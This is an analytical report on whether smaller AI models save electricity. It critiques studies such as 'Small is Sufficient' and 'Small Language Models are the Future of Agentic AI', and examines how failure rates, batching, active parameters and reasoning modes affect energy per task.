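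"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" proposes that a company convert an existing agent by recording the requests it sends to the large model, removing personal data, grouping the requests into recurring tasks, and fine-tuning a small model (training it further) for each group. The paper suggests that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for fine-tuning. It estimates that small models could take over about 60% of the requests in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These estimates are judgements based on reading how the three open-source agents work, not on replacing their models and measuring the result.

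Belcak and colleagues answer three objections:

1. **A large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, as the scaling laws predict.** They reply that scaling studies keep the design fixed, whereas developers can design a small model to be small and then fine-tune it for one task. They add that a small model can afford to reason for longer, and that the agent's software has already broken hard problems into easy ones.
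2. **Large models are cheaper in practice because one provider can keep them busy with everyone's requests, while a specialised model sits idle.** They accept this as a valid view and say that the answer depends on the case, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models.
3. **The industry has already committed itself to large models.** They call this a distinct possibility, but think the advantages of small models could overcome it.

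Thompson and colleagues independently support the reply to the scaling objection. They warn that studies can exaggerate the value of size by shrinking a large design and measuring how much worse it performs, because the shrunken version may perform badly only because it wasn't designed to be small.

The reply about idle models is weaker. Elsworth and colleagues attributed part of Google's energy savings to keeping machines busier, which would be harder for a company running a dozen specialised models of its own.

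Belcak and colleagues also have a different aim from sobriety. They hope that lower costs will speed the spread of agents through office work, which could raise total electricity use even if each step takes less. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, shares their preference for small models by default and keeps large ones for the hardest cases, such as long documents and safety-critical judgements.

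### When a small agent uses more energy

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, tested the idea by counting energy for each task an agent completes, including its failed attempts. If every step has to succeed and the agent starts again after a failure, then

energy per completed task = energy per step × steps / (reliability per step)^steps

Suppose a small model gets each step right 95% of the time and a large one 99%, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step. On a task of 20 steps, the small model needs about 2.8 attempts on average and the large one 1.2, so the small model's energy advantage falls from tenfold to about fourfold. At 56 steps the two use about the same energy, and on longer tasks the large model uses less.

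Siraj and Barbati then ran 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on two artificial agent tasks and measured how much energy the chips used. On tasks of 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy as one with 27 billion. On tasks of 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. The formula correctly predicted the point at which one model starts to use more energy than another, to within the observed range, in 72 of 88 cases.

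By their formula, if fine-tuning raised the small model's success rate in the example from 95% to 98% per step, the large model would not overtake it until about 227 steps. An agent that stops as soon as it notices a failed step also wastes less, which lets the small model keep its advantage over longer tasks. Belcak and colleagues' case therefore holds for short tasks and for well-trained specialists, but weakens when one small generalist has to do a long task alone.

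Long tasks cause a further problem because the model has to keep track of more text. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports strong results from small models trained to use tools, but finds that research tasks requiring very long documents exceed the limits of its 8- and 30-billion-parameter models. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) notes that models lose track of relevant information as their input grows, and that this affects small models more. It also suggests that the newest open-weight models have improved the outlook.

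### Three premises

The case for choosing small models has three premises: usefulness levels off as models grow, most requests gain little from a larger model, and users, or someone acting for them, can tell which model is adequate. If any of these is false, the advice to use a small model either lowers quality too much or saves too little energy.

The first premise depends heavily on which test people use. A test on which every good model scores 95% will make any two of them look equal, whatever their size. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call such a test saturated: its top models have scores too close to tell apart, near the highest that anyone has reached. They examined 60 benchmarks for language models and measured each with the formula

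saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The result runs from 0 to 1, and 29 of the 60 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high.

The saturation score can hide a real difference between models. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. Akhtar and colleagues treat the test as if it had about 32 questions (the square root of 1,000), to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the comparison. The standard error is then 6.2 points, R is 0.48 and saturation is 0.79. Yet the fifth-best model makes 80 mistakes, compared with 50 for the best. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.1 points and the gap would be clear. When Akhtar and colleagues changed this setting, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order but only about a fifth stayed in the same category, so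 the count of 29 is approximate.

A flat curve can therefore mean that models have mastered the task or that the test is too coarse to separate them. Akhtar and colleagues regard mastery as real progress if the test measures the task well. They also warn that a plateau at a low score may end when a new kind of model arrives, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools.

This is a serious problem for the language curve in Varoquaux and colleagues, which comes from the 2023 version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's comparison of downloadable models under identical conditions. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face explained that it had replaced the tests because scores were levelling off. The new tests, used from June 2024, were harder and included MATH and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. The curve also predates reasoning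 models and the wide use of agents, whose long tasks magnify small differences between models.

Varoquaux and colleagues also call benchmarks "unrepresentative proxies" for performance in real use. They direct this criticism at people who justify scale by citing record scores, but it applies equally to their own six curves.

Harder tests do not prove that larger models are better, however. The jump in FrontierMath scores, for example, may not have come from extra parameters. *Green AI*, by Schwartz and his co-authors, left open whether there is a point at which larger models stop being worthwhile, and the answer probably differs for each task.

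### The reply that most use is routine

Defenders of small models can accept all of this and reply that most people ask for summaries, translations, emails and short pieces of code, not answers to research-level mathematics questions. Tests of these everyday tasks may be saturated because the models really can do them, in which case the new, harder tests would not matter to most users.

Siraj and Barbati describe an experiment that provides some evidence for this. A system sent each of 500 business prompts to either a cheaper or a stronger model. Its answers were sufficient 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% when the stronger model handled every prompt, and it cost 37.4% less. The sample was small and covered one kind of work, and the system could still use the stronger model for prompts that needed it. Estimating how many of people's actual requests small models could handle requires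 data on what people ask.

Even if most requests are routine, the others may use most of the electricity. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and each of the others uses 50 times as much energy, because it involves long reasoning or an agent. The routine 90% then account for only 15% of the electricity, and moving all of them to a model that uses a tenth of the energy would save 14% of the total. The IEA's calculation that short chats use less than 1% of data-centre electricity is consistent with this. For energy, the NVIDIA argument matters more than the case for small models in everyday chatbots, because it concerns the steps inside agents, which use more energy.

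The premise that users can identify an adequate model is the least tested. Varoquaux and colleagues concede that no benchmark can show whether a model suits a particular purpose. They want researchers to report the energy and computing resources that models use alongside performance, and to define the state of the art as the set of models that no alternative can match with fewer resources. That would help buyers rule out wasteful models, but they would still have to know how much performance their task requires.

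A company with thousands of recorded requests can find out whether a small model is sufficient by running it on them and checking the answers, but someone who asks a question once can't. They don't see a bill for the energy wasted by a model that is too large, and they may not notice a wrong answer from one that is too small.

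## The two futures estimated in terawatt-hours

The main estimate of the electricity at stake comes from *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at Université Côte d'Azur and CNRS, the French national research centre. It compares a "bigger-is-better" future, in which everybody runs the best-performing AI model, with a "small-is-sufficient" future, in which people choose much smaller models that perform about as well.

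"Small is Sufficient: Reducing the World AI Energy Consumption Through Model Selection" estimates that small-is-sufficient would cut the electricity AI uses for inference by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh in 2025, and that bigger-is-better would increase it by 111%. The two futures differ only in which existing models people run, so switching to smaller ones requires no new models or chips.

There is no record of every AI request in the world, so the study had to estimate energy use indirectly. It took the most common tasks, picked a small and a large model for each, measured the energy that models use, and calculated how consumption would change if requests moved from one model to another. It then applied the resulting percentages to other people's estimates of AI's total electricity use.

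### Choosing the tasks and the models

Da Silva Barros and colleagues selected every kind of task with more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face, the website that hosts most downloadable models. These tasks account for over 22 billion downloads, or 97.3% of the site's total. They include writing text, translating, recognising speech, labelling photographs and forecasting from tables of data. The team then added mathematical reasoning, writing code and grouping similar texts, for a total of 14 tasks.

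For each task they found a public benchmark that covered many models, and took a model's score on it as its "utility". They called the model with the highest score the best-performing one. To find the "energy-efficient" model, they looked at models scoring less than 5% below the best and chose the one with the highest ratio of score to size:

efficiency = utility / number of parameters

Models with such similar scores can differ in size by a factor of ten or more, so in practice this rule picks the smallest model in the group or one near it. The table shows the results for eight of the tasks. The last two columns follow from the paper's scores and energy measurements.

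| Task | Energy-efficient model | Best-performing model | Energy saved | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 8 billion parameters, 8,035 J | 73 billion, 35,529 J | 77% | Under 5% |
| Code generation | 7 billion, 7,518 J | 33 billion, 21,036 J | 64% | 1% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 7 billion, 7,688 J | 14 billion, 12,004 J | 36% | 18% |
| Translation | 738 million, 111 J | 11 billion, 442 J | 75% | 0.3% |
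| Text classification | 435 million, 5,825 J | 8 billion, 12,833 J | 55% | 4% |
| Speech recognition | 73 million, 724 J | 1 billion, 3,726 J | 81% | 11% |
| Image generation | 3 billion, 2,626 J | 3 billion, 3,215 J | 18% | 6% |
| Time series forecasting | 616,000, 405 J | 14 million, 5,607 J | 93% | Under 5% |

A joule (J) is the energy used by one watt in one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules. Each figure covers a whole test workload, such as one short story for text generation, 100 audio clips for speech recognition, or 10,000 film reviews for text classification. The energy figures can therefore be compared within a row but not between rows.

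In four tasks (speech recognition, image generation, object detection and answering questions about images), no smaller model came within 5% of the best, so the researchers accepted a larger loss, of up to 18.2%. Their published scores also show losses above 5% in mathematical reasoning and audio classification, which they don't list as exceptions. The 5% limit therefore holds for at most eight of the 14 tasks.

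A percentage loss also means different things on different scales. The image generation benchmark uses Elo ratings, which come from people voting between pairs of pictures. The efficient model is rated 1,056 and the best one 1,123, a loss of 6%. Under the standard Elo formula, this 67-point gap means people prefer the better model's picture about 59% of the time. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so subtracting 1,000 from both would turn the 6% loss into 54% without changing that prediction. The paper's average of utility losses across tasks is therefore only a rough guide to what users would notice.

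### Four stages of a task

Switching to the energy-efficient model saves no energy for people who already use it or a smaller one. Da Silva Barros and colleagues therefore looked at which models people use, and described four stages a task goes through as it matures.

| Stage | Models available | What most people use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each larger model is much better than the last | Models far behind the best | Mathematical reasoning |
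| 2 | Very good large models have appeared | Older, smaller and weaker models | Text classification |
| 3 | Gains from size are small, and efficient small models have appeared | Large models | Speech recognition |
| 4 | Good models exist at many sizes | A mixture of small and large models | Image classification |

The potential energy savings are greatest at stage 3, when a good small model exists but most people still run a large one. In speech recognition, for example, most use a large version of OpenAI's Whisper, although a much smaller version is available. Redirecting requests to the smaller version would save more than 80% of the energy.

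In Stage 2, by contrast, most people have not yet moved to the large models. In text classification, many still use BERT, a small Google model from 2018 that scores 30% below the best. These users have little energy to save now. Model selection matters more when they change models, because they could choose either the best one, with 8 billion parameters, or the efficient one, with 435 million.

By stage 4, people have already made part of the saving. Switching from the best image classification model to the efficient one saves 69.6% of the energy, according to the paper. Switching from the models people use today saves only 37.9%, according to the slides for a talk in Rennes, *Small is Sufficient* (Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025).

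Habit and hardware also affect which models people use. Developers often choose a small model because it fits on the chip they own, or an old one because they know its name. Members of the public use very large models through websites and never see the hardware. Either group can end up with a model that is a poor choice in both size and quality.

The stages describe how these tasks have developed, and a task can later move to a different stage. Image classification scores rose quickly after 2012 and levelled off around 2021, which gave researchers time to make smaller models that performed as well. Text generation may have returned to an earlier stage since the researchers collected their data, because reasoning models and agents have made the best systems much better than the rest on hard tasks.

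### Turning size into energy

The researchers measured energy by running models on their own machines with CarbonTracker, which reads the power sensors built into a computer's processor and graphics chip. They checked it against a physical power meter on 54 models. The two differed by only 3.42% on average, but the largest model in the check had 4.2 billion parameters. The researchers also subtracted the idle machine's power from the meter's readings, so the check did not cover the energy used to keep machines ready, which made up 10% of Google's energy figure for a Gemini prompt.

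They could not run every model, and some were too large for their hardware. So they looked for a formula to fill in the gaps. In a test of about 240 models for images, speech and text, energy roughly followed a power law in size, the same kind of curve as the scaling laws:

E = 10^β × P^α

Here E is the energy for the workload, P is the number of parameters, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each task. The exponent α sets how quickly energy rises with size. If it were 1, a model with a tenth of the parameters would use a tenth of the energy. The fitted exponents were all lower, from 0.27 to 0.84, with a median of 0.59.

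To compare two models for the same task, β cancels out, and a model ten times smaller uses 10^−α as much energy. The possible savings are then:

- 46% at the lowest exponent (10^−0.27 = 0.54).
- 74% at the median (10^−0.59 = 0.26).
- 86% at the highest (10^−0.84 = 0.14).

So a tenfold cut in size nearly halves the energy at worst, but the saving depends heavily on the task.

The researchers fitted each task's curve to measurements of only two models, the efficient one and the best one. In time series forecasting, the best model has 22.7 times the parameters and used 13.8 times the energy, which gives log 13.8 / log 22.7 = 0.84, the highest exponent they report. In text classification, 18.4 times the parameters took 2.2 times the energy, which gives 0.27, the lowest. A curve like this always passes through both points, so the fit can't show how far the task's other models are from it. The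 test of 240 models supports the general shape of the curve for three kinds of task, but not the exact exponent for each of the others.

The formula also leaves out every factor except size. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists others that can substantially change the energy needed for the same workload, including the hardware, the length of the text and batching (serving many requests at once).

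### What moving the requests would save

With an energy estimate for each model, da Silva Barros and colleagues compared three situations.

In the first comparison, moving from the best model to the efficient one reduces energy use by 65.8% and utility by 3.9%, averaged over the tasks. This saving applies to people who always use the best model, but many people don't.

The next estimate starts from the models people use now. It assumes that anyone using a model larger than the efficient one for their task switches to the efficient one, and everyone else keeps their current model. This would save 27.8% of energy on average, with savings for individual tasks ranging from 1% to 98%. Translation and image generation would each save over 40% because the popular models for these tasks are large.

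Average utility rises by 4% in this case. Some popular models are both larger and worse than the efficient one, so their users would get better answers with less electricity. Utility falls most in speech recognition, by 5.7%. But the rule doesn't move users of models smaller than the efficient one, so the many users of BERT would keep their weaker results.

This scenario is a poor example of sobriety in the strict sense because utility rises, and someone who stops using an outdated, oversized model isn't giving up capability. The researchers estimated that if people accepted worse results, savings could reach 74%, with a utility loss of 16.1%. The step from 27.8% to 74% is much closer to what the French tradition means by sobriety, and it is the part users are likely to resist.

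They estimated that energy use would rise by 111.2% if everyone used the best model. This figure seems to follow from the other two. If the small-model future uses 72.2% of today's energy, and the efficient models use 34.2% as much as the best ones, then the best models would use 0.722 / 0.342 = 2.11 times today's energy.

If that is how they calculated it, 111% is too low by their own method, because it ignores people who already use models smaller than the efficient one. Suppose the efficient model uses 4 J a request and the best model 12 J. One person uses a tiny model at 1 J and another a large one at 10 J, so today they use 11 J between them. In the small-model future, the second person switches to the efficient model and the total falls to 5 J. Tripling that, because the best model uses three times as much as the efficient one, gives 15 J. But if both people used the best model, the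 total would be 24 J.

### From percentages to terawatt-hours

Da Silva Barros and colleagues report the saving in terawatt-hours but not the total it comes from. If the 31.9 TWh saved is 27.8% of the total, the total is 31.9 / 0.278, or about 115 TWh in 2025. In the slides, the increase under bigger-is-better is 112%, or 128.74 TWh, which also implies a total of about 115 TWh. The same calculation works for the other years and places they cover.

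| AI inference | With today's mix of models | Small is sufficient | Bigger is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 115 TWh | 83 TWh | 242 TWh |
| United States, 2025 | 58 TWh | 42 TWh | 123 TWh |
| World, 2028 | 381 TWh | 275 TWh | 805 TWh |
| United States, 2028 | 150 TWh | 109 TWh | 318 TWh |

The bigger-is-better future uses nearly three times as much electricity as the small-is-sufficient one, a gap of about 160 TWh in 2025. The small-is-sufficient future is 32 TWh below current use, and the bigger-is-better future, in which everyone moves to the best models, is 128 TWh above it. The 32 TWh saving is less than 7% of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025.

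The researchers equate the worldwide savings with the output of five nuclear reactors in 2025 and 17 in 2028, which is a little over 6 TWh per reactor. They equate the American savings of 16.25 TWh in 2025 and 41.8 TWh in 2028 with the output of two and seven reactors.

The researchers based the totals on other publications, not on the energy measurements. For the United States, they used projections from a 2024 report on the country's data centres and assumed that 60% of AI's electricity goes to inference. For the world, they used a March 2024 study by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres. If either total is wrong, the terawatt-hours change in proportion but the percentages stay the same.

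The world totals look high beside the IEA's figures. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used at most about 155 TWh in 2025 for training and inference together. If 60% of that was inference, model selection would have saved about 26 TWh instead of 32. The IEA expects these data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030, while the researchers' total implies 381 TWh for inference alone in 2028. If inference is also 60% of the 2030 figure and model selection saves 27.8% of that, the saving is 78 TWh, compared with the researchers' 106 TWh for 2028. AI run in other data centres is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

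The American total of 150 TWh is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which puts AI at about 22% of data-centre consumption and the whole sector at 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. On those figures, AI inference would use 43 to 77 TWh. The 22% may describe an earlier year, since the 150 TWh total would require AI to use 43% to 77% of the sector's electricity in 2028.

The paper's abstract describes the 27.8% as a reduction in "AI energy consumption", but the figure applies only to inference. If inference uses 60% of AI's electricity, model selection would cut the total by about 17%, because it doesn't reduce the energy used for training.

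### Downloads as a measure of use

AI companies don't publish how often people run each model, so the researchers used monthly downloads from Hugging Face instead. Downloads are a weak sign of use, since someone can download a model once and run it a billion times, or download it every day and never run it.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, studied about 1,500 leading open language models and found that roughly 75% of their downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They warn that automated tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models. But a large company's installation can count as a single download.

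For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to count each user at most once a day. They counted 2.2 billion downloads between 2020 and August 2025, a tenth of the 22 billion that da Silva Barros and colleagues counted for their tasks. The two counts don't cover exactly the same models and dates, but the gap suggests that most downloads in the larger count are repeats. Longpre and colleagues also found that models from before 2023 get a disproportionate number of downloads from outdated automatic software. For instance, an automated test for vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses.

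This probably makes the 27.8% too low. If automatic downloads inflate the counts for small, old models such as BERT and GPT-2, people use larger models on average than the researchers assumed, and would save more energy by switching to smaller ones.

Longpre and colleagues still consider filtered downloads by far the most reliable public measure of which open models people adopt, and Lambert and Brand report that downloads correlate strongly with other data on use. Downloads and use match less closely for individual developers. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, but on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in January 2026 with 31% and 27% of the tokens from open models. OpenRouter's data are also biased, according to Longpre and colleagues, because its users favour models that are hard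 to get elsewhere.

The most popular chatbots have no download counts, so Da Silva Barros and colleagues used estimates of website visits, which put the GPT-4 family at more than three billion visits a month. A visit may include a single question or an afternoon of work, and visits can't be converted into downloads. When the researchers averaged the savings across tasks, they weighted each task by its Hugging Face downloads, so ChatGPT's heavy use didn't give text generation any more weight in the final figure.

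### Averaging by downloads instead of joules

The weighting causes a problem even if downloads measure use perfectly. The 27.8% is the average percentage saving across tasks, weighted by downloads. But the total saving depends on how much energy each task uses, and requests for different tasks can use very different amounts.

Suppose people make 100 requests. Ninety are for a light task that takes 1 J each, and model selection saves 60% of that. The other ten are for a heavy task that takes 100 J each, and model selection saves 10%. Weighted by requests, the average saving is

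(90 × 60% + 10 × 10%) / 100 = 55%

The light request uses 90 J and the heavy one uses 1,000 J, for a total of 1,090 J. Model selection saves 54 J (60%) on the light request and 100 J (10%) on the heavy one. Together that is 154 J, or 14% of the total, whereas averaging the two percentages gives 35%.

The average can also underestimate the saving. If the light task saves 10% and the heavy one 60%, the average is 15%, but the actual saving is 9 J plus 600 J, or 56% of the total.

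The researchers' own measurements show that differences this large are realistic. Their efficient text classification model used 5,825 J to sort 10,000 film reviews, or about 0.6 J each. Their efficient text generation model used 8,035 J on one short story, nearly 14,000 times as much. Yet the average gives a download of either type of model the same weight.

Text generation probably accounts for a much larger share of the world's AI electricity use than of downloads, so the true saving should be closer to the saving for that task than to the 27.8% average. It could be considerably more than 27.8%, since moving from the best text model to the efficient one saves 77%, but it could be less if most people already use small models. Weighting the average by each task's energy use would require the number of requests for each task, which only the companies serving them know.

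### Laboratory joules and production watt-hours

The 8,035 J comes to 2.2 Wh, more than nine times Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt, although the laboratory model has only 8 billion parameters. The two figures may not be directly comparable.

The 8,035 J figure depends on how much text the model wrote, and the paper's appendices describe two prompts. One asks for a 2,000-token story, and the researchers used it to check CarbonTracker against the power meter. The other asks for a 50-token story, and they used it to measure how energy varies with size and to estimate the energy of the key models. The 8,035 J comes from the 50-token prompt.

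If the model wrote 50 tokens, it used about 160 J for each. The graphics card, an Nvidia A40, draws at most 300 watts, so 8,035 J would run it at full power for 27 seconds, which is a very long time for a model of this size to write a sentence or two. The model may have ignored the limit and kept writing, or the measurement may have included something else, such as loading the model. If it wrote 2,000 tokens, the energy would be a more plausible 4 J per token. This 40-fold difference is too large for the figure to serve as an estimate of a typical request.

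Even with a known length, the comparison would be unfair to the small model, because the researchers sent single requests to one machine. Google's chips process many requests at once, which spreads the energy across them. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) makes the same point about home computers, which usually need more energy per token than a data centre.

These problems affect the scenarios less than the individual figures, because the scenarios use only the ratio between two models' energy use. If both models generated the same amount of text under the same conditions, an error that doubled both energy estimates would cancel out. It would not cancel out if one model generated three times as much text as the other, or if data centres kept the popular large models busy and left the small ones half idle.

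### Missing sizes and newer models

OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their main models, so the researchers put estimates from EcoLogits, a tool for calculating the footprint of AI models, into the energy formula. If a model is half as large as estimated, the formula overstates its energy by about 50% at the median exponent (2^0.59 = 1.5). Such errors matter because these models receive so many visits.

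The bigger-is-better scenario doesn't show what would happen if everyone used the largest commercial systems, because the key models that the researchers list are all ones anyone can download. The "best" model for text generation is Alibaba's Qwen2 from 2024, with 73 billion parameters, and the "best" for mathematical reasoning is a 14-billion-parameter model from 2023. According to the formula, someone who moved from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters to Qwen2 would use less energy, even though the scenario describes a rapid shift to larger models.

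None of the key language models writes out long reasoning before answering. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* describes an experiment in which reasoning models produced an average of 543.5 extra tokens per question, compared with 37.7 for standard models. If energy rises in proportion to the length of the text, someone who switched to a model ten times smaller but turned on its reasoning mode could use more electricity than before. Model selection, as da Silva Barros and colleagues define it, compares model sizes, so this switch would count as a saving.

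The mix of models is also changing. Longpre and colleagues found that the average downloaded model in 2025 had 17 times as many parameters as in 2020, but the projections for 2028 apply percentage savings from the earlier mix. If people keep moving to larger models, the potential saving in 2028 will be larger than estimated, but if AI companies quietly replace large models with distilled ones, some of the saving will already have happened.

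The estimate also leaves out the electricity for training models and manufacturing chips. Both could be higher if people always chose larger models, which would widen the gap between the two futures. The researchers hope to extend their work to the whole life of a model. They also assume that people would send the same number of requests in either future, even though small models would use less electricity per request.

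## Whether smaller models use less energy

The estimates in terawatt-hours predict a model's energy use from its size alone. Size matters, but generating a long answer or running on a mostly idle chip can outweigh a tenfold difference in size, so a smaller model sometimes uses more electricity than a larger one.

### What sets the energy of a request

While a chip processes a question, most of the work is arithmetic. While it generates the answer, it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, and Adolf notes that it spends most of this phase waiting for the data. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at half a byte each takes up 35 GB. Adolf calculates that moving those 35 GB once takes about 1.1 joules with the type of memory used in data centres and 3.9 joules with ordinary graphics memory, though the underlying measurements date from 2017.

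A mixture-of-experts model's active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, for example, has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

Precision is the number of bits the computer uses to store each parameter. Developers commonly publish models in a 16-bit format (BF16), and many also release an 8-bit version (FP8), which halves the data the chip has to move.

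With batching, the chip fetches the parameters once per step for all the conversations in the batch, so if 32 people are waiting for their next token, each accounts for a thirty-second of the 1.1 joules. Each conversation also needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far. The cache grows with every token, so a long conversation takes more energy per token and leaves less memory for other conversations.

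Batching, or serving several requests at once, helps most when texts are short. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that the energy per output token of a model with 8 billion parameters falls rapidly at first as the batch grows, then more slowly. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that, for ten-token answers on data-centre chips, serving 16 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per token 6.3-fold when the input was about 500 tokens long, but only 1.2-fold when it was about 4,000. Mixture-of-experts models had higher fixed energy use on a lightly loaded chip, so they need a busy one to give their full benefit.

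Energy per token can also mislead. Suppose reading a question takes 100 J and writing each token takes 1 J. A 10-token answer takes 110 J, or 11 J per token, while a 1,000-token answer takes 1,100 J, or 1.1 J per token. The longer answer uses a tenth as much energy per token but ten times as much in total.

### General-purpose and specialised models

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, made the first systematic comparison of the energy that different kinds of model use for inference. They tested 88 models across ten tasks. On average, classifying 1,000 texts took 0.002 kWh, generating 1,000 very short texts took 0.047 kWh, and generating 1,000 images took 2.9 kWh, more than a thousand times as much as classification. Energy use depended more on the task than on the model's size.

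One study compared models trained for a single task with general-purpose models that follow instructions. To judge whether reviews were positive or negative, a specialised model based on Google's BERT emitted 0.32 grams of greenhouse gas per 1,000 reviews. A general-purpose model with 2.8 billion parameters emitted 2.66 grams, and one with 7 billion emitted 4.67 grams, about 15 times as much as the specialised model. All three ran on the same electricity supply, so the differences in emissions reflect differences in energy use.

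Size doesn't explain the whole gap. In finding answers in a passage, a specialised version of BERT with about 340 million parameters emitted 0.70 grams, while a general-purpose model with only 222 million emitted 2.36. Luccioni and colleagues attribute such differences to how the models answer. A specialised model only chooses among a few fixed options, whereas a general-purpose model generates words from its entire vocabulary.

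Within a family of general-purpose models, the smaller ones used less energy, but the savings were modest. The largest Flan-T5 model had 50 times the parameters of the smallest and used 3.2 times the energy. The test conditions probably reduced the measured difference. Luccioni and colleagues ran one request at a time on a server with eight chips and counted the power of the seven idle ones, which adds a similar amount of energy to every second of work, whatever the size of the model.

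The general-purpose models were also more accurate on average at classifying text, and some specialised models were much less accurate than others of similar size. A company therefore has to check a specialised model's answers before using it. Luccioni and colleagues found no convincing evidence that well-defined tasks require general-purpose models.

### What 86 models used on busy chips

A more recent study, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (October 2026), comes much closer to how large providers run their models. Zeyu Yang and Wes Armour of the University of Oxford measured 86 releases from eleven model families, with between 0.8 billion and 400 billion parameters. Half were mixture-of-experts models. Counting each reasoning setting separately, they tested 134 configurations.

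Yang and Armour tested each configuration on seven benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. They grouped the models by the memory they needed and ran them on six platforms, from a consumer graphics card to a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. They sent requests faster than the chips could accept them, so that the batches stayed full, and discarded the start and end of each run.

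The energy figures cover only the chips, not the host computers or cooling. Each figure is the total for a typical run through a whole benchmark, which can contain more than a thousand questions, so it is much larger than the figure for a single request.

Yang and Armour found that the number of active parameters was a weak guide to energy use. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with energy was 0.28 to 0.52 for active parameters, depending on the platform, and 0.70 to 0.79 for the number of tokens written.

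These correlations were calculated separately for each platform, where model sizes varied less than in the whole study. Size would probably predict energy use better across the full range, from 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. But people who run their own models usually choose among those that fit their hardware, and for them parameter count is a poor guide to energy use.

Token counts are a better guide to energy use, but they still put 18–24% of pairs of configurations in the wrong order. On the consumer card, Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy as Gemma-4-E2B to write almost the same number of tokens. The first has 12 billion parameters and the second uses about 2 billion at a time, so size explains only part of the gap. Memory may explain some of the rest. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model fills about 24 GB of a 32 GB card, which leaves little room for the cached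 data of other conversations and so limits the batch size.

Yang and Armour then looked for configurations on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no alternative scored at least as high with less energy. Only 21 of the 82 configurations in their main comparison were on it. The others used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy, depending on the platform, as an alternative that scored at least as high. The largest difference was 27-fold, between two models of similar total size.

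| | Granite-4.2-30b, thinking | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, not thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 30 billion | 26 billion |
| Active parameters | 30 billion | 4 billion |
| Average score | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| Energy per benchmark run | 1,307 Wh | 49 Wh |

Gemma would be only 18% ahead of Granite on da Silva Barros and colleagues' ratio of score to total parameters. But Granite uses 7.5 times as many parameters for each token and thinks before answering, and the ratio reflects neither difference. If energy rose in proportion to active parameters, and thinking multiplied Granite's energy use by the study's average of 3.7, Granite would use about 28 times as much energy as Gemma. This is close to the measured factor of 27, partly by luck, since neither assumption is exact.

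A very large model can use the least energy. Among the 29 configurations that scored at least 80% on competition mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its medium reasoning setting used the least energy per correct answer, at 1.5 Wh. It has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion at a time. GLM-4.7, which uses 32 billion at a time and ran on different hardware, used the most, at 50 Wh.

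Switching from Granite to Gemma saves energy without lowering the score, so most of the saving available here comes from efficiency, not sobriety. People who already use a model on the energy-score frontier can save more only by accepting a lower score. In each hardware group, a model that ran without reasoning scored within five points of the best model and used between a sixth and a quarter of its energy.

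### What thinking costs

Yang and Armour measured the effect of a reasoning mode by running the same model on the same hardware with thinking off and then on. Across 44 such pairs, thinking multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. In eight of the pairs, the score was lower with thinking on.

The benefit of thinking varied much more than the energy it used. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. Models that already scored well without thinking gained the least.

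Part of Qwen's loss came from the limits on answer length, which ranged from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens depending on the benchmark. Four of its models hit the limit on 25–62% of requests, and an answer cut off before its conclusion usually counts as wrong. If the unfinished answers had been right as often as the finished ones, these models would have scored between 78 and 88. That assumption is optimistic, and completing the answers would also have used more energy.

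Yang and Armour tested this by raising the token limit for four models to as high as 128,000. Scores on the 2026 competition mathematics problems rose by 7 to 25 points, and the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. For the last doubling of the limit, one Nemotron model used 1 Wh per extra point and GLM-5.3-Flash used 239 Wh. The last tokens of a very long answer took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first, because the model's growing notes meant the chips could serve fewer requests at once.

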